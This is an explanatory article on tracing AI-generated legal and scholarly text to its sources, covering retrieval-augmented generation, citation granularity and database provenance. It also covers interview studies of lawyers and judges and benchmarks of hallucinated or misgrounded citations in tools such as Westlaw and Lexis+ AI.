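# Tracing AI-Generated Legal and Academic Text to Its Sources

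## What does it mean to trace AI-written text to its source?

Tracing AI-written text means finding, for a given stretch of it, the document it rests on and the place in that document. The record of where the text came from is its provenance. Attribution is the act of linking a generated statement to a source offered as its basis, and its most familiar form is the small number after a sentence in a chatbot's answer. (Whether a person or a model wrote the words is a different question, and a matter of record-keeping.)

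A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one word fragment at a time. This process does not attach a source to the text. The model's knowledge from training is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge stays fixed once training ends and may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. A model working from its parameters alone sometimes invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. It can produce something that looks like a reference, but it generates the reference by the same kind of prediction. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

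Here is an invented example, with a made-up statute and a made-up judgment about tenants who report a defect late:

> Source A, a statute: "The tenant shall give written notice within 30 days of discovering the defect."
>
> Source B, a judgment: "Late notice may be excused only where the landlord already knew of the defect."
>
> Generated sentence: "A tenant must give written notice within 30 days, and a court may excuse late notice."

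The generated sentence reads like competent legal prose, and each half clearly relates to one of the sources. But it leaves out the condition that the judgment depends on.

### From a pile of documents to a cited answer

The usual way to give a model sources is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The system searches a document collection, adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt (the text the model receives before it starts writing), and has the model answer from them.

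Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into passages, often called chunks, because whole statutes and judgments are too long to search and use as single units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words, with a little overlap, and it can cut mid-thought. This is a particular problem in law because, as Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) note in *StrucChunk*, a subsection that states an exception makes no sense without the rule it modifies. When a standard method split India's Code of Criminal Procedure, only 7.7% of the boundaries it produced matched the code's own. The researchers then cut along the code's sections instead, copied in cross-referenced text and improved the search. The share of test questions for which the right section appeared among the top five results rose from 56% to 80%, and most of that gain came from the splitting. In the tenant sentence,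 if a cut fell after "Late notice may be excused", a model that received only the first half would miss the part about the landlord.

The system then builds an index of the passages. For keyword search, the index records which words occur in which passages. For search by meaning, a separate program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The same model turns each incoming question into a vector, and the system fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that the language model plays no part in the search in this basic form. Keyword search works well for section numbers and proper names but poorly for paraphrase. Search by meaning can handle paraphrase but may miss an exact citation,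 so many systems run both and merge the results.

Either kind of search can retrieve text from the wrong document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested a standard system on 362 non-disclosure agreements, which tend to be nearly identical apart from names and dates. More than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. A lawyer who opened one of those passages would have found a real clause, perhaps even with the right wording, but from somebody else's contract. Adding a one-line summary of the parent document to every passage reduced these errors.

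The first search is broad, so many systems use a second, slower model to rank the passages it finds. The system then adds the top-ranked passages to the prompt alongside the question. Models make poorer use of their material as the prompt grows, so the system leaves out the lower-ranked passages, and they have no effect on that answer.

Sources A and B are now in the model's prompt. As it writes, both these sources and its training influence each word. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, stress that standard RAG does not link its output to sources unless developers add a mechanism for it. One simple mechanism is to instruct the model to answer from the supplied context and cite a source for each claim, as the pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does. The model generates these citations the same way it generates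 the rest of the text, so they can also be wrong.

In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls this sequence instead of the designer. It issues a search, receives the results, and then either searches again or answers. Tang and colleagues treat this control as the dividing line between the two designs; both still split, index and search the documents. There is more to trace in an agentic system, however, because it may take quite different paths through the documents for two different questions.

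### How fine a link can be

A link has two ends, and each can be coarse or fine. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, separate the size of the generated text that carries the link (usually a sentence) from the size of the source text it leads to, which may be anything from a whole document down to a few words. The common combinations, applied to the tenant example, look like this:

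| Level of the link | What the reader opens | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The judgment, from the top | That B exists, comes from the right court and concerns tenants |
| Passage | The paragraph of B on late notice | That B deals with the point, and in what context |
| Sentence | A and B, for the generated sentence as a whole | That both sources bear on the sentence |
| Claim | B alone, for "a court may excuse late notice" | Whether B bears out that one statement |
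| Phrase | "may be excused only where the landlord already knew of the defect", for "may excuse late notice" | Which words the model kept, changed or dropped |

A claim here is the smallest part of a sentence that can be true or false by itself. The generated sentence has two.

With a sentence-level citation to A and B, the sentence looks sound because its clauses about a deadline and excuses match a statute about the deadline and a judgment about excuses. A reader in a hurry would accept it. A phrase-level link pairs "may excuse late notice" with "may be excused only where the landlord already knew of the defect", which makes the missing condition hard to overlook. Linking "within 30 days" to the statute shows a smaller omission, since the statute counts the days from discovery of the defect. The generated sentence would give false hope to a tenant whose landlord knew nothing of the defect,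 and a lawyer who signed it would have misstated the law, even though it could be defended as literally true because courts may excuse late notice in some cases.

Linking specific words to their sources is more convenient for readers than linking whole sentences. Most attribution methods work sentence by sentence, and Hirsch and colleagues observe that a sentence usually contains several facts, so a reader who doubts one of them has to go through the whole sentence and all its sources. They propose letting the reader highlight the words in doubt. Their system first rewrites the highlighted words so that they stand alone, replacing "they" with "consumers" in one example, and then searches for the source words that support the rewritten statement.

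Linking from a small piece of generated text helps, but the source excerpt that the link opens can be too small. If the phrase link had opened only the matching words in B, "Late notice may be excused", the reader would have seen near-perfect agreement and been reassured by an excerpt that left out the qualifications. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found a related problem in how models choose their evidence. They gave four models whole documents cut into numbered units of between one and 32 sentences, asked for cited answers, and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. Citation quality was lowest with units of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Moving from the finest units to the best size improved citation quality by a median of 40%, with almost no effect on whether the answers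 were correct. In the paper's illustration, a model cites only the sentence that names Alberic III, although the relationship stated in its answer appears in the adjacent sentences. An automated judge, which agreed exactly with human annotators 81% of the time, did the scoring, and the models always had the right document, so the size of the effect in a working legal tool is unknown. Still, the tenant example also suggests that a link should start from a small piece of the generated text and open enough of the source to include the qualifications.

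Few research systems trace text that finely, in either the AI-written text or the source. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, whose search ended in February 2025, 43% of studies cited whole documents and 40% cited paragraphs. 12% cited sentences and 2% cited single words or word fragments, though work on these finer levels was growing faster.

Comparing claims can reveal what an answer leaves out of its sources, which links from the answer alone cannot do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool for scholars that breaks both the generated answer and the source papers into claims and matches the two sets. It marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer omits. In the tenant example, such a tool could list "the landlord must already have known" as a claim in B that is missing from the answer, even if the reader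 had not suspected an omission.

A link can also carry a label for what the model did with the source. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to label each link as quotation, compression or inference. The models handled quotation well but inference badly, although inference is where readers most need the help. Both halves of the tenant sentence are compressions, and labeling them that way would at least warn readers that the model had left out some of the source's words.

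### The place a value came from and the records that justify it

Database researchers studied a simpler version of this problem long before language models. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two things people want to know when they ask where a piece of data came from. Where-provenance is the location from which a query copied the data. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced its presence in the query's result.

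Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists the tours each agency offers. A query for the names and numbers of all agencies with boat tours returns several results, including HarborCruz, 831-3000. The where-provenance of the phone number is the phone cell in HarborCruz's row of the agency table. The why-provenance of the result is that row together with the row for HarborCruz's boat trip to Monterey. The query copies nothing from the tour row, but HarborCruz would not be in the results without it. A set of records that is enough to produce a result is called a witness, and a result can have several. For example, another agency, BayTours, runs two boat tours, and the row for either tour, together with the agency's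 own row, is enough to include BayTours in the results.

The tenant sentence has the same structure. The where-provenance of "30 days" is the place in Source A where it appears. The justification for "a court may excuse late notice" must include B's whole sentence, with its condition. It arguably includes A as well, because notice is late only relative to the deadline, which is in A. A display that showed only where the words came from would miss this fuller justification.

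The analogy with databases is limited because a query copies values exactly, while a language model paraphrases, so there is often no copied value to locate. Even in databases, the source of a value can depend on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show two queries that always return the same rows but copy the agency's name from different tables. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) offers a definition that also works for language models. Let *T* be the full source text, *Q* the question and *L*(*T*, *Q*) the model's answer. A selection *P* of sentences from *T* is a verifiable provenance if *L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *L*(*T*, *Q*), that is, if the same model gives the same answer from the selection alone. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer, which makes it similar to a smallest possible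 witness. A verifiable provenance explains the model's answer whether or not that answer is right. For the tenant sentence, the minimal selection might well be A and B, even though the sentence is misleading.

### Retrieved, cited, supporting, influential

Much confusion about AI citations comes from not distinguishing four relations between a source and a text. A source is *retrieved* if the search put it into the prompt. It is *cited* if the output names it. It is *supporting* if a careful reader would accept the claim based on it. It is *influential* if the model would have written something different without it.

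Support and influence are the pair most often confused, partly because two research communities have used the word "attribution" for them. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call them corroborative and contributive attribution. For support, they start from an existing test, in which a source P supports a statement s if "According to P, s" rings true. A source can influence a statement without agreeing with its content, and it need not be in the prompt, because training documents count too. Their legal example needs both kinds of attribution, because a lawyer wants sources confirming that a generated document follows local law and also wants to know which earlier documents its concepts came from.

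Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The answer may have come from the document, or it may have come from training, and the model then picked a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which happened.

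Sources A and B may differ in the same way. Many real rules set a 30-day deadline, so a model trained on them might have written the first clause even if it had not received A. In that case, A is retrieved, cited and supporting, but not influential. B could be the reverse case. The model may well have taken the idea of excusing late notice directly from B, but B does not support the unqualified claim. The citation to B is therefore misgrounded, meaning that the source is real but does not support the statement it is attached to. Researchers can measure how often citations are misgrounded.

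A source can influence an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) sorts retrieved documents by whether the answer cites them and whether removing them changes the output. In its worked example, a small model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, one of the cited documents fell below their threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents rose above it. This single example is weak evidence, because the threshold sits at or near the median, so about half the documents will almost always count as influential. The average change score was also 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, which means that removing almost any document altered the output drastically. These changes may reflect an unstable model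 more than the influence of those seven documents.

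## Why do lawyers and scholars want to trace each phrase?

Lawyers, judges and scholars answer for what they put their names to, even if a machine wrote the first draft. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on focus groups with 12 UK judges, five from the Supreme Court. One participant said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and therefore have to check it all. This responsibility explains why professionals want sources, but a list of references at the end of a draft might be enough. The evidence that some of them want individual phrases linked to sources comes mostly from one interview study.

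### What 22 legal professionals asked for

For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals over Zoom for 60 to 75 minutes each. The participants worked in several countries and averaged 16.5 years in the profession. They included in-house counsel, law firm associates and four legal academics. Twenty of the 22 had already used AI assistants such as ChatGPT at work.

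The researchers showed each participant three unusual prototypes to get past existing beliefs about what AI can do, and asked what would be useful in the participant's own job, given that such a tool existed. One prototype grays out the less important words of a document, one lines up similar sentences from many documents, and one, CorpusStudio, shows writers how earlier documents phrased similar sentences. The sample text came from research papers on human-computer interaction. The first participant tried the tools directly, but searching those papers produced nothing of legal interest, so later participants saw a demonstration and had a longer discussion instead. Nobody in the study tested a source display on legal text.

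Several participants asked for some form of provenance, at different points in the conversation:

| Participant | Request | Topic at the time |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | Click-through from drafted language to the source where it originated | Ideas for new writing tools |
| P19 | Source inspection on hover, ideally inside a licensed research platform such as Westlaw | Ideas for new writing tools |
| P16 | An optional, source-backed reason for each suggested sentence completion | Ideas for new writing tools |
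| P22 | Disclosure of what a ready-made collection contains, without which P22 would not at first use the tool for academic work | CorpusStudio |
| P9 | Answers linked to exact source references | Conditions for adopting a tool |
| P17 | Power to supply and control the database behind the output | Faults of current reading tools |

Each row describes a feature that one participant wanted. In their discussion, Swoopes and colleagues write that legal professionals stressed the need to trace outputs to specific source texts, which makes the demand sound more general than it does in their results. The researchers did not ask all 22 participants about these features, so the study can't show how many of the others would have agreed. Participants also didn't have to choose between a source link and a cheaper or faster tool.

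The requests would also require different things. P5 wanted to know where wording came from, which in legal drafting may well be an older contract that somebody copied. P9 wanted a reference for an answer, whatever its wording. P17 and P22 were concerned with the whole collection. A link to an exact passage would not help P22 much if the collection's contents were undisclosed, because the reader could not tell what else the search might have found or missed.

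### Small words and the people who wrote them

The reasons for wanting the original words have broader support than any particular feature. Nine of the 22 participants worried that the graying prototype would lead them to miss something important. P21 pointed to the difference between "must", which imposes a duty, and "may", which allows a choice. P13 mentioned "at least" and "at minimum", and P11, who needed to read every word of a document, mentioned commas. Swoopes and colleagues say that swapping "will" and "shall" can also matter.

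A language model that paraphrases can easily make such a change, as it did with "only where" in the tenant example. Judges in the UK focus groups also stressed word choice and nuance, since much of their job is to work out what somebody else's words mean and then express that meaning in their own.

One of those judges had tested an AI system on a legal question whose answer the judge knew. The system made up some citations but also identified the right case. It then summarized that case as deciding the opposite of what it did, in language obviously taken from the judgment. The judge noticed the error only because they already knew the law. A display that only matched wording would have led back to the right document and made the answer look better than it was.

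Legal research products can produce similar errors. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in US public defense, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. One participant said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity might answer that the courts are split and cite a case for the conditions under which the defense applies. The citation is misgrounded because the case does not state those conditions.

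Legal weight also depends on who wrote the words and in what setting. A sentence may bind other courts if it comes from a court's ruling, but not if it comes from the losing side's brief. In the interviews by Swoopes and colleagues, P20 wanted help telling more authoritative sources from less authoritative ones in briefs and case law. P12 wanted to see who said what, and how legislators, regulators and enforcers each used a term. A public defender told Cheong and colleagues about a tool that failed to account for setting. Asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial (ending a trial without a verdict) because of conduct after the trial, the tool returned a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial. The decision concerned a later trial, so the court had not ruled on the question.

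For the same reason, the reader needs to see the court, the date and the part of the document that the words come from, as well as the excerpt itself. A UK judge came close to asking for this, telling Solovey and colleagues that AI might become useful for legal research if developers trained it on authoritative collections and it cross-referenced everything, so that a user could see immediately that a source was genuine. That would expose an invented case, but not the Missouri error, where the case was real.

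### What a summary leaves out

Swoopes and colleagues also report that ten participants preferred the graying prototype to ordinary AI summaries, while four preferred the summaries. P14's "big problem" with summaries was not knowing what the AI had dropped. P6 liked having the surrounding text on the same page, because checking a summary means going back to the original document for context.

US federal judges raised similar worries in a larger survey. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. Answering an open question about AI in the judiciary, one judge feared glossing over some nuance when delegating to human staff and thought AI multiplied that risk. Another wrote that nothing can replace reading the parties' submissions. A third had heard from a colleague about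 an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified.

Links to sources would expose the invented witness, because a reader who clicked on the supposed testimony would find nothing behind it. They would not reveal the lost nuance, because the summary contains no phrase that links to it. One of the UK judges explained that people who browse the case papers come across "something that doesn't fit", or an unexpected piece of support, without looking for it, and that this is lost when they stop opening the documents. A link that opens the whole document at the right place preserves some of that chance, while an isolated excerpt preserves very little. Tools that list what an answer omits, as PaperTrail does for scholarly papers, address the problem more directly.

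However, the UK judges agreed that a case sometimes involves more documents than anyone can read, and that AI may find things that would take a person far too long to discover. In such cases, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is to read only some of the documents, which also leaves things out.

### Credit, and citing what one has read

A scholar can get in trouble over a correct sentence if its wording or central idea came from somebody else and that person is not credited. Citing a different source that supports the sentence does not fix this, so scholars need to know where the text came from as well as whether it is true. P22 told Swoopes and colleagues that academic norms limit the reuse of even clear, well-established descriptions, so writers have to restate them in their own words. P7 wanted a tool to warn the writer when a draft was getting too close to its sources.

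Scholars should also have read what they cite. P22 saw a risk that people would use AI for literature reviews and cite without reading. P14 felt "ethically" compelled to read the whole of any document that a text cited. A reader with that standard would still need to read the full source after following a link to the exact sentence. Such links could even encourage citing without reading, since a writer who has seen the one relevant sentence may feel entitled to cite the paper.

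The interview evidence on scholars is limited. Swoopes and colleagues spoke to four legal academics, who may not want the same things as historians or biologists.

### The cost of checking

Professionals could get all of this without new technology by opening and reading every source, but that takes time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who drafts a filing with AI and must decide how much effort to spend checking whether a quotation is faithful, whether an argument overstates its authority and whether the analysis is sound. American Bar Association guidance permits less checking if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. A lawyer who cannot run such tests must either verify everything, and lose much of the time the tool saved, or take a significant risk. Past experience with a tool is also a poor guide, because the tool's performance can change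 even under the same version name.

Phrase-level links would make some of these checks faster. Comparing a quotation with its source takes seconds if the source opens at the right line, and a lawyer can often tell from the surrounding paragraph if the text overstates what an authority says. Links help much less with the third check, because an argument can be unsound even if every statement in it has a good source.

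Public defenders already check AI output in a similar way. They have hours of police video and recorded calls to review, and some use AI transcripts. Participants in a study by Cheong and colleagues said they would search a transcript for a keyword and then listen to the original recording at that timestamp. Like a pinpoint citation, the timestamp lets them find the relevant passage without listening to hours of recordings. All 17 participants stressed that a person must verify AI output, although one expected people under time pressure to be tempted to accept it without checking.

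Lawyers may have a lot to check in AI-generated text. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a RAG application with access to a small set of relevant briefs. Problems appeared in 66% of the outputs, including invented citations and incorrect references to the source material. The paper adds that generative models reveal little about their sources, which makes it difficult for attorneys to verify the output.

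Judges rely partly on other people's checking. One judge surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues has between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, and is unlikely to notice invented cases or quotations in a brief unless the opposing lawyer points them out. If the brief's author could pass on working links to the exact passages, the judge's staff could check more of it, though none of the judges quoted here asked for that.

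Outside law and scholarship, *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports interviews with user-experience practitioners, who design products and study how people use them. The main reason they gave for losing trust in generative AI was its lack of sources and evidence, which four of them mentioned. Three participants said they had not thought to verify the AI's responses while working, which suggests that people can want sources without habitually checking them.

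### How widespread is the demand?

Surveys and larger interview projects show broad agreement that professionals must verify AI output, but they provide little detail on how. More than 60% of the judges who responded to Jaitley and colleagues' survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. The survey mainly covered use, training, policies and general outlook, so it does not measure what share of judges want links to sources. The nearest thing to a request for links is a comment that AI has value "so long as the cited sources are verified".

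*Judicial use of generative AI*, a project involving the National Center for State Courts, interviewed 13 US judges, all early adopters. Fictitious cases and party names were among their main concerns, and all 13 insisted that judges must remain the decision-makers. Both points are reasons to check AI-generated text, but a judge with these views could be satisfied with an ordinary list of authorities rather than a source for each phrase.

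Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) advises courts to adopt professional legal tools that link content to authoritative sources and keep audit trails. The report draws on 17 interviews, nine of them with judges or judicial officers, but presents this advice as the view of the company's own institute. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells AI tools of the kind the report recommends.

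### Readers and drafters who want something else

The four participants who preferred AI summaries to the graying prototype had different reasons. P11 valued interpretation and compared a good summary to talking a document over with another person. P15 kept trying to read the gray words and so found the page harder to read. P8 thought summaries were easier for people who might otherwise avoid reading, and P21 liked their clear-cut output.

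P11 and P21 had also insisted on reading legal text word by word. A lawyer who is going to read the original anyway may want an AI tool to add something the original lacks, such as an outline or a second opinion. P21, for example, used AI to outline documents and then checked the results by hand. For such a reader, source links inside the summary may do little more than save some searching.

Extra steps also put people off. P3 said that CorpusStudio involved "a lot of steps" and that using it was not the act of writing, and P21 called it a little cumbersome. CorpusStudio is a tool for consulting examples, so these complaints may not apply to a link that opens with one click. But they suggest that a display that interrupts drafting at every phrase would annoy people who otherwise approve of sources.

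Lawyers and scholars disagree most about borrowed text. CorpusStudio blocks copying to discourage plagiarism, which suits the academic writers it was built for. P21 pointed out that commercial contracts typically start from templates, and that drafters are expected to borrow and adjust language. P11 described law firms reusing earlier work with minimal changes. The public defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed usually drafted motions from templates or past motions circulated in their offices. Nobody in these settings needs to credit the author of a standard clause, so these lawyers lack one of scholars' main reasons for tracing text.

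These drafters wanted to use earlier documents for comparison. P17 wanted to compare arbitration clauses and see which wording was common, and P18 wanted to know whether a clause followed standard practice or stood out. P21 imagined dragging an email of changes requested by a client or counterparty into a tool that would compare them with the standard terms and mark the key differences in a Word document. In such work, most of the text has a known and ordinary origin, and the lawyer should focus on the few words that differ from it.

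## How often do the cited sources fail to support the text?

Lawyers who want to check only the doubtful parts of a draft need to know how often its citations fail and in what way. Published failure rates range from about 1% to well over 90%, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Five ways for a citation to fail

The tenant example, with its made-up statute (A) and judgment (B), can illustrate all five:

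| Failure | In the tenant example | What a reader must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A citation to a judgment that no court ever gave | Search for the case |
| Real source, no support | B cited for "a court may excuse late notice" | Read B's sentence, including its condition |
| Out-of-date source | A cited for the 30-day deadline after a new law made it 60 | Find out what happened to A later |
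| Citation too coarse, or to the wrong place | B cited without a paragraph number, or with the wrong one | Read the whole judgment |
| No citation | The deadline stated without a source | Research the point from scratch |

Invented cases get most of the publicity, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Invented cases are also the easiest failure to catch, at least with a complete database. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI checkers that relied on CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. The test included 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in CourtListener. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them as invented.

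A real source that does not support the text is harder to spot than an invented one. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a US appeals court considered a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer.

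*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the forum, the stage of the proceedings and the source's status, as well as its wording. For example, a sentence from an overruled judgment is worthless as authority even if it matches the generated text word for word.

Coarse citations are a failure because they pass the work to the reader. In a 2024 case that Liu and colleagues describe, a federal court in Ohio told an attorney that it would disregard citations to case law without pinpoint references. Wrong pinpoints are also the hardest error for software to find. When the researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, their best checker at finding errors, built on GPT-5, caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of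 the wrong page numbers. For many cases, the page numbers are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. The checker also raised many false alarms, since only 41% of what it flagged was a planted error. (The checkers also found more than ten citation typos that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, which predate ChatGPT.)

### Recall and precision

Two rates measure these failures. Citation recall is the share of generated statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

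Suppose a draft has five sentences and six citations. The first three sentences have four citations between them, and each citation supports its sentence. The fourth has no citation, and the fifth has two that don't support it. Three of the five sentences are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 63% here.

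Precision and recall are both needed because a system can raise one without helping the reader much. If it deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. The draft would mislead less, but the lawyer would still have to research two sentences.

Some studies instead score whole answers, and count an answer as a failure if anything in it is wrong. By that standard, the example draft is one failure out of one. Long answers are more likely to fail. If each citation independently had a 5% chance of failing, about 40% of answers with ten citations would contain at least one failed citation.

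### Why judges of support disagree

All these measures depend on somebody deciding whether a source supports a statement. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. People with legal expertise graded the tools' answers using written criteria, and another grader then marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.77. That is good for a task of this kind, but the two sets of grades still differed on 15% of the answers.

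Reading every source by hand is slow, so newer studies often use a language model as the judge. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, had one model check each claim against its cited source and a second model, from another company, recheck 57 of the claims. The two models agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68. A person also labeled 65 claims without seeing the first model's labels, and their kappa with that model fell below the minimum of 0.55 that the researchers had set in advance. Much of the disagreement was about whether a link worked, which can change from day to day, but kappa was still only 0.52 on the 35 claims where neither had trouble opening the source. The samples are small and not identical, but they suggest that agreement between two models is a poor substitute for agreement with a person.

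Some of the disagreement comes from the question itself, since careful judges could differ over whether a source supports a statement like "a court may excuse late notice", which is literally true but incomplete. Judges also differ in how much of the source they read and how much background knowledge they bring, and their instructions may differ. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the system supplied, regardless of the documents' quality. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as misgrounded if it relied on law from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it reported that law accurately.

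### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before testing the tools on them, to avoid accusations of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake for the tool to notice. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

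The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters' practice guides. They also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They called an answer hallucinated if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. These results are the source of the often quoted range of 17% to 33%. All three tools did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, properly cited answer 65% of the time, Westlaw's tool about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI only 19%, mainly because most of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they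 had more room for errors.

A link to the right document often would not reveal the errors. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. U.S.*, for the opposite of what the Court decided. In another answer, it attributed to a court a position that the judgment described as the defendant's. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and supported this by citing the later case that overturned it.

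The figures of 17% to 33% are shares of answers, and they include answers that were simply wrong. Later papers often mistakenly describe them as a rate of hallucinated citations. The researchers checked the citations only in answers that were otherwise correct, so a lawyer cannot use these figures to work out what share of the citations would fail.

Both companies objected, according to the legal technology news site LawSites. The first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, which the company said was the wrong tool for researching primary law. The complaint was fair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without getting it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers' test of that tool produced the 33% figure.

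LexisNexis said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, that the study defined hallucination broadly, and that it had released a better version in late April, around the end of the testing. Its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations" meant that each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would keep that promise. The company promised to avoid the first failure in the table above, but the study also counted the second and third, which lawyers can't catch just by checking that a link opens.

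### Newer tests of commercial tools

The products have changed since 2024, so those rates are out of date. Newer evaluations exist, but *From Process to Evidence* points out that studies of legal AI measure different tasks and that each covers only particular tools at one point in time.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis that survey the laws of all 50 states. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The answer key came from a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the same team had helped develop, scored 83%.

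The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the key. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" 596 times when the answer in the key was "no", often citing a real statute on a related subject. Asked whether Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it cited provisions on recovering food-stamp overpayments and on child support, none of which grants that power. However, Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received.

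The answer key also had errors. The researchers read the statutes behind 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the key marked wrong, and found that 135 of the answers were right. The government's attorneys had missed those provisions in a survey that takes a team more than six months. Correcting these errors raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not recheck all of the commercial tools' answers. The same corrections would probably raise the score of Westlaw's tool, which leaned toward "yes", and lower that of Lexis+ AI, which leaned toward "no".

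The 65% for Lexis+ AI from 2024 is for open-ended answers with valid citations, while the later 64% is for yes-or-no answers, which random guessing would get right half the time. The two figures therefore don't show whether the tool has improved.

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI benchmarking company Vals AI, is more favorable. In July 2025, the company put 200 research questions from US law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Graders marked the cited sources separately, and the specialist tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT on that mark. It reflects whether the sources were relevant, valid and sufficient for the answer, so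 it doesn't measure citation precision.

Vendors could withdraw from the Vals AI test before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. The results therefore do not apply to Westlaw or Lexis.

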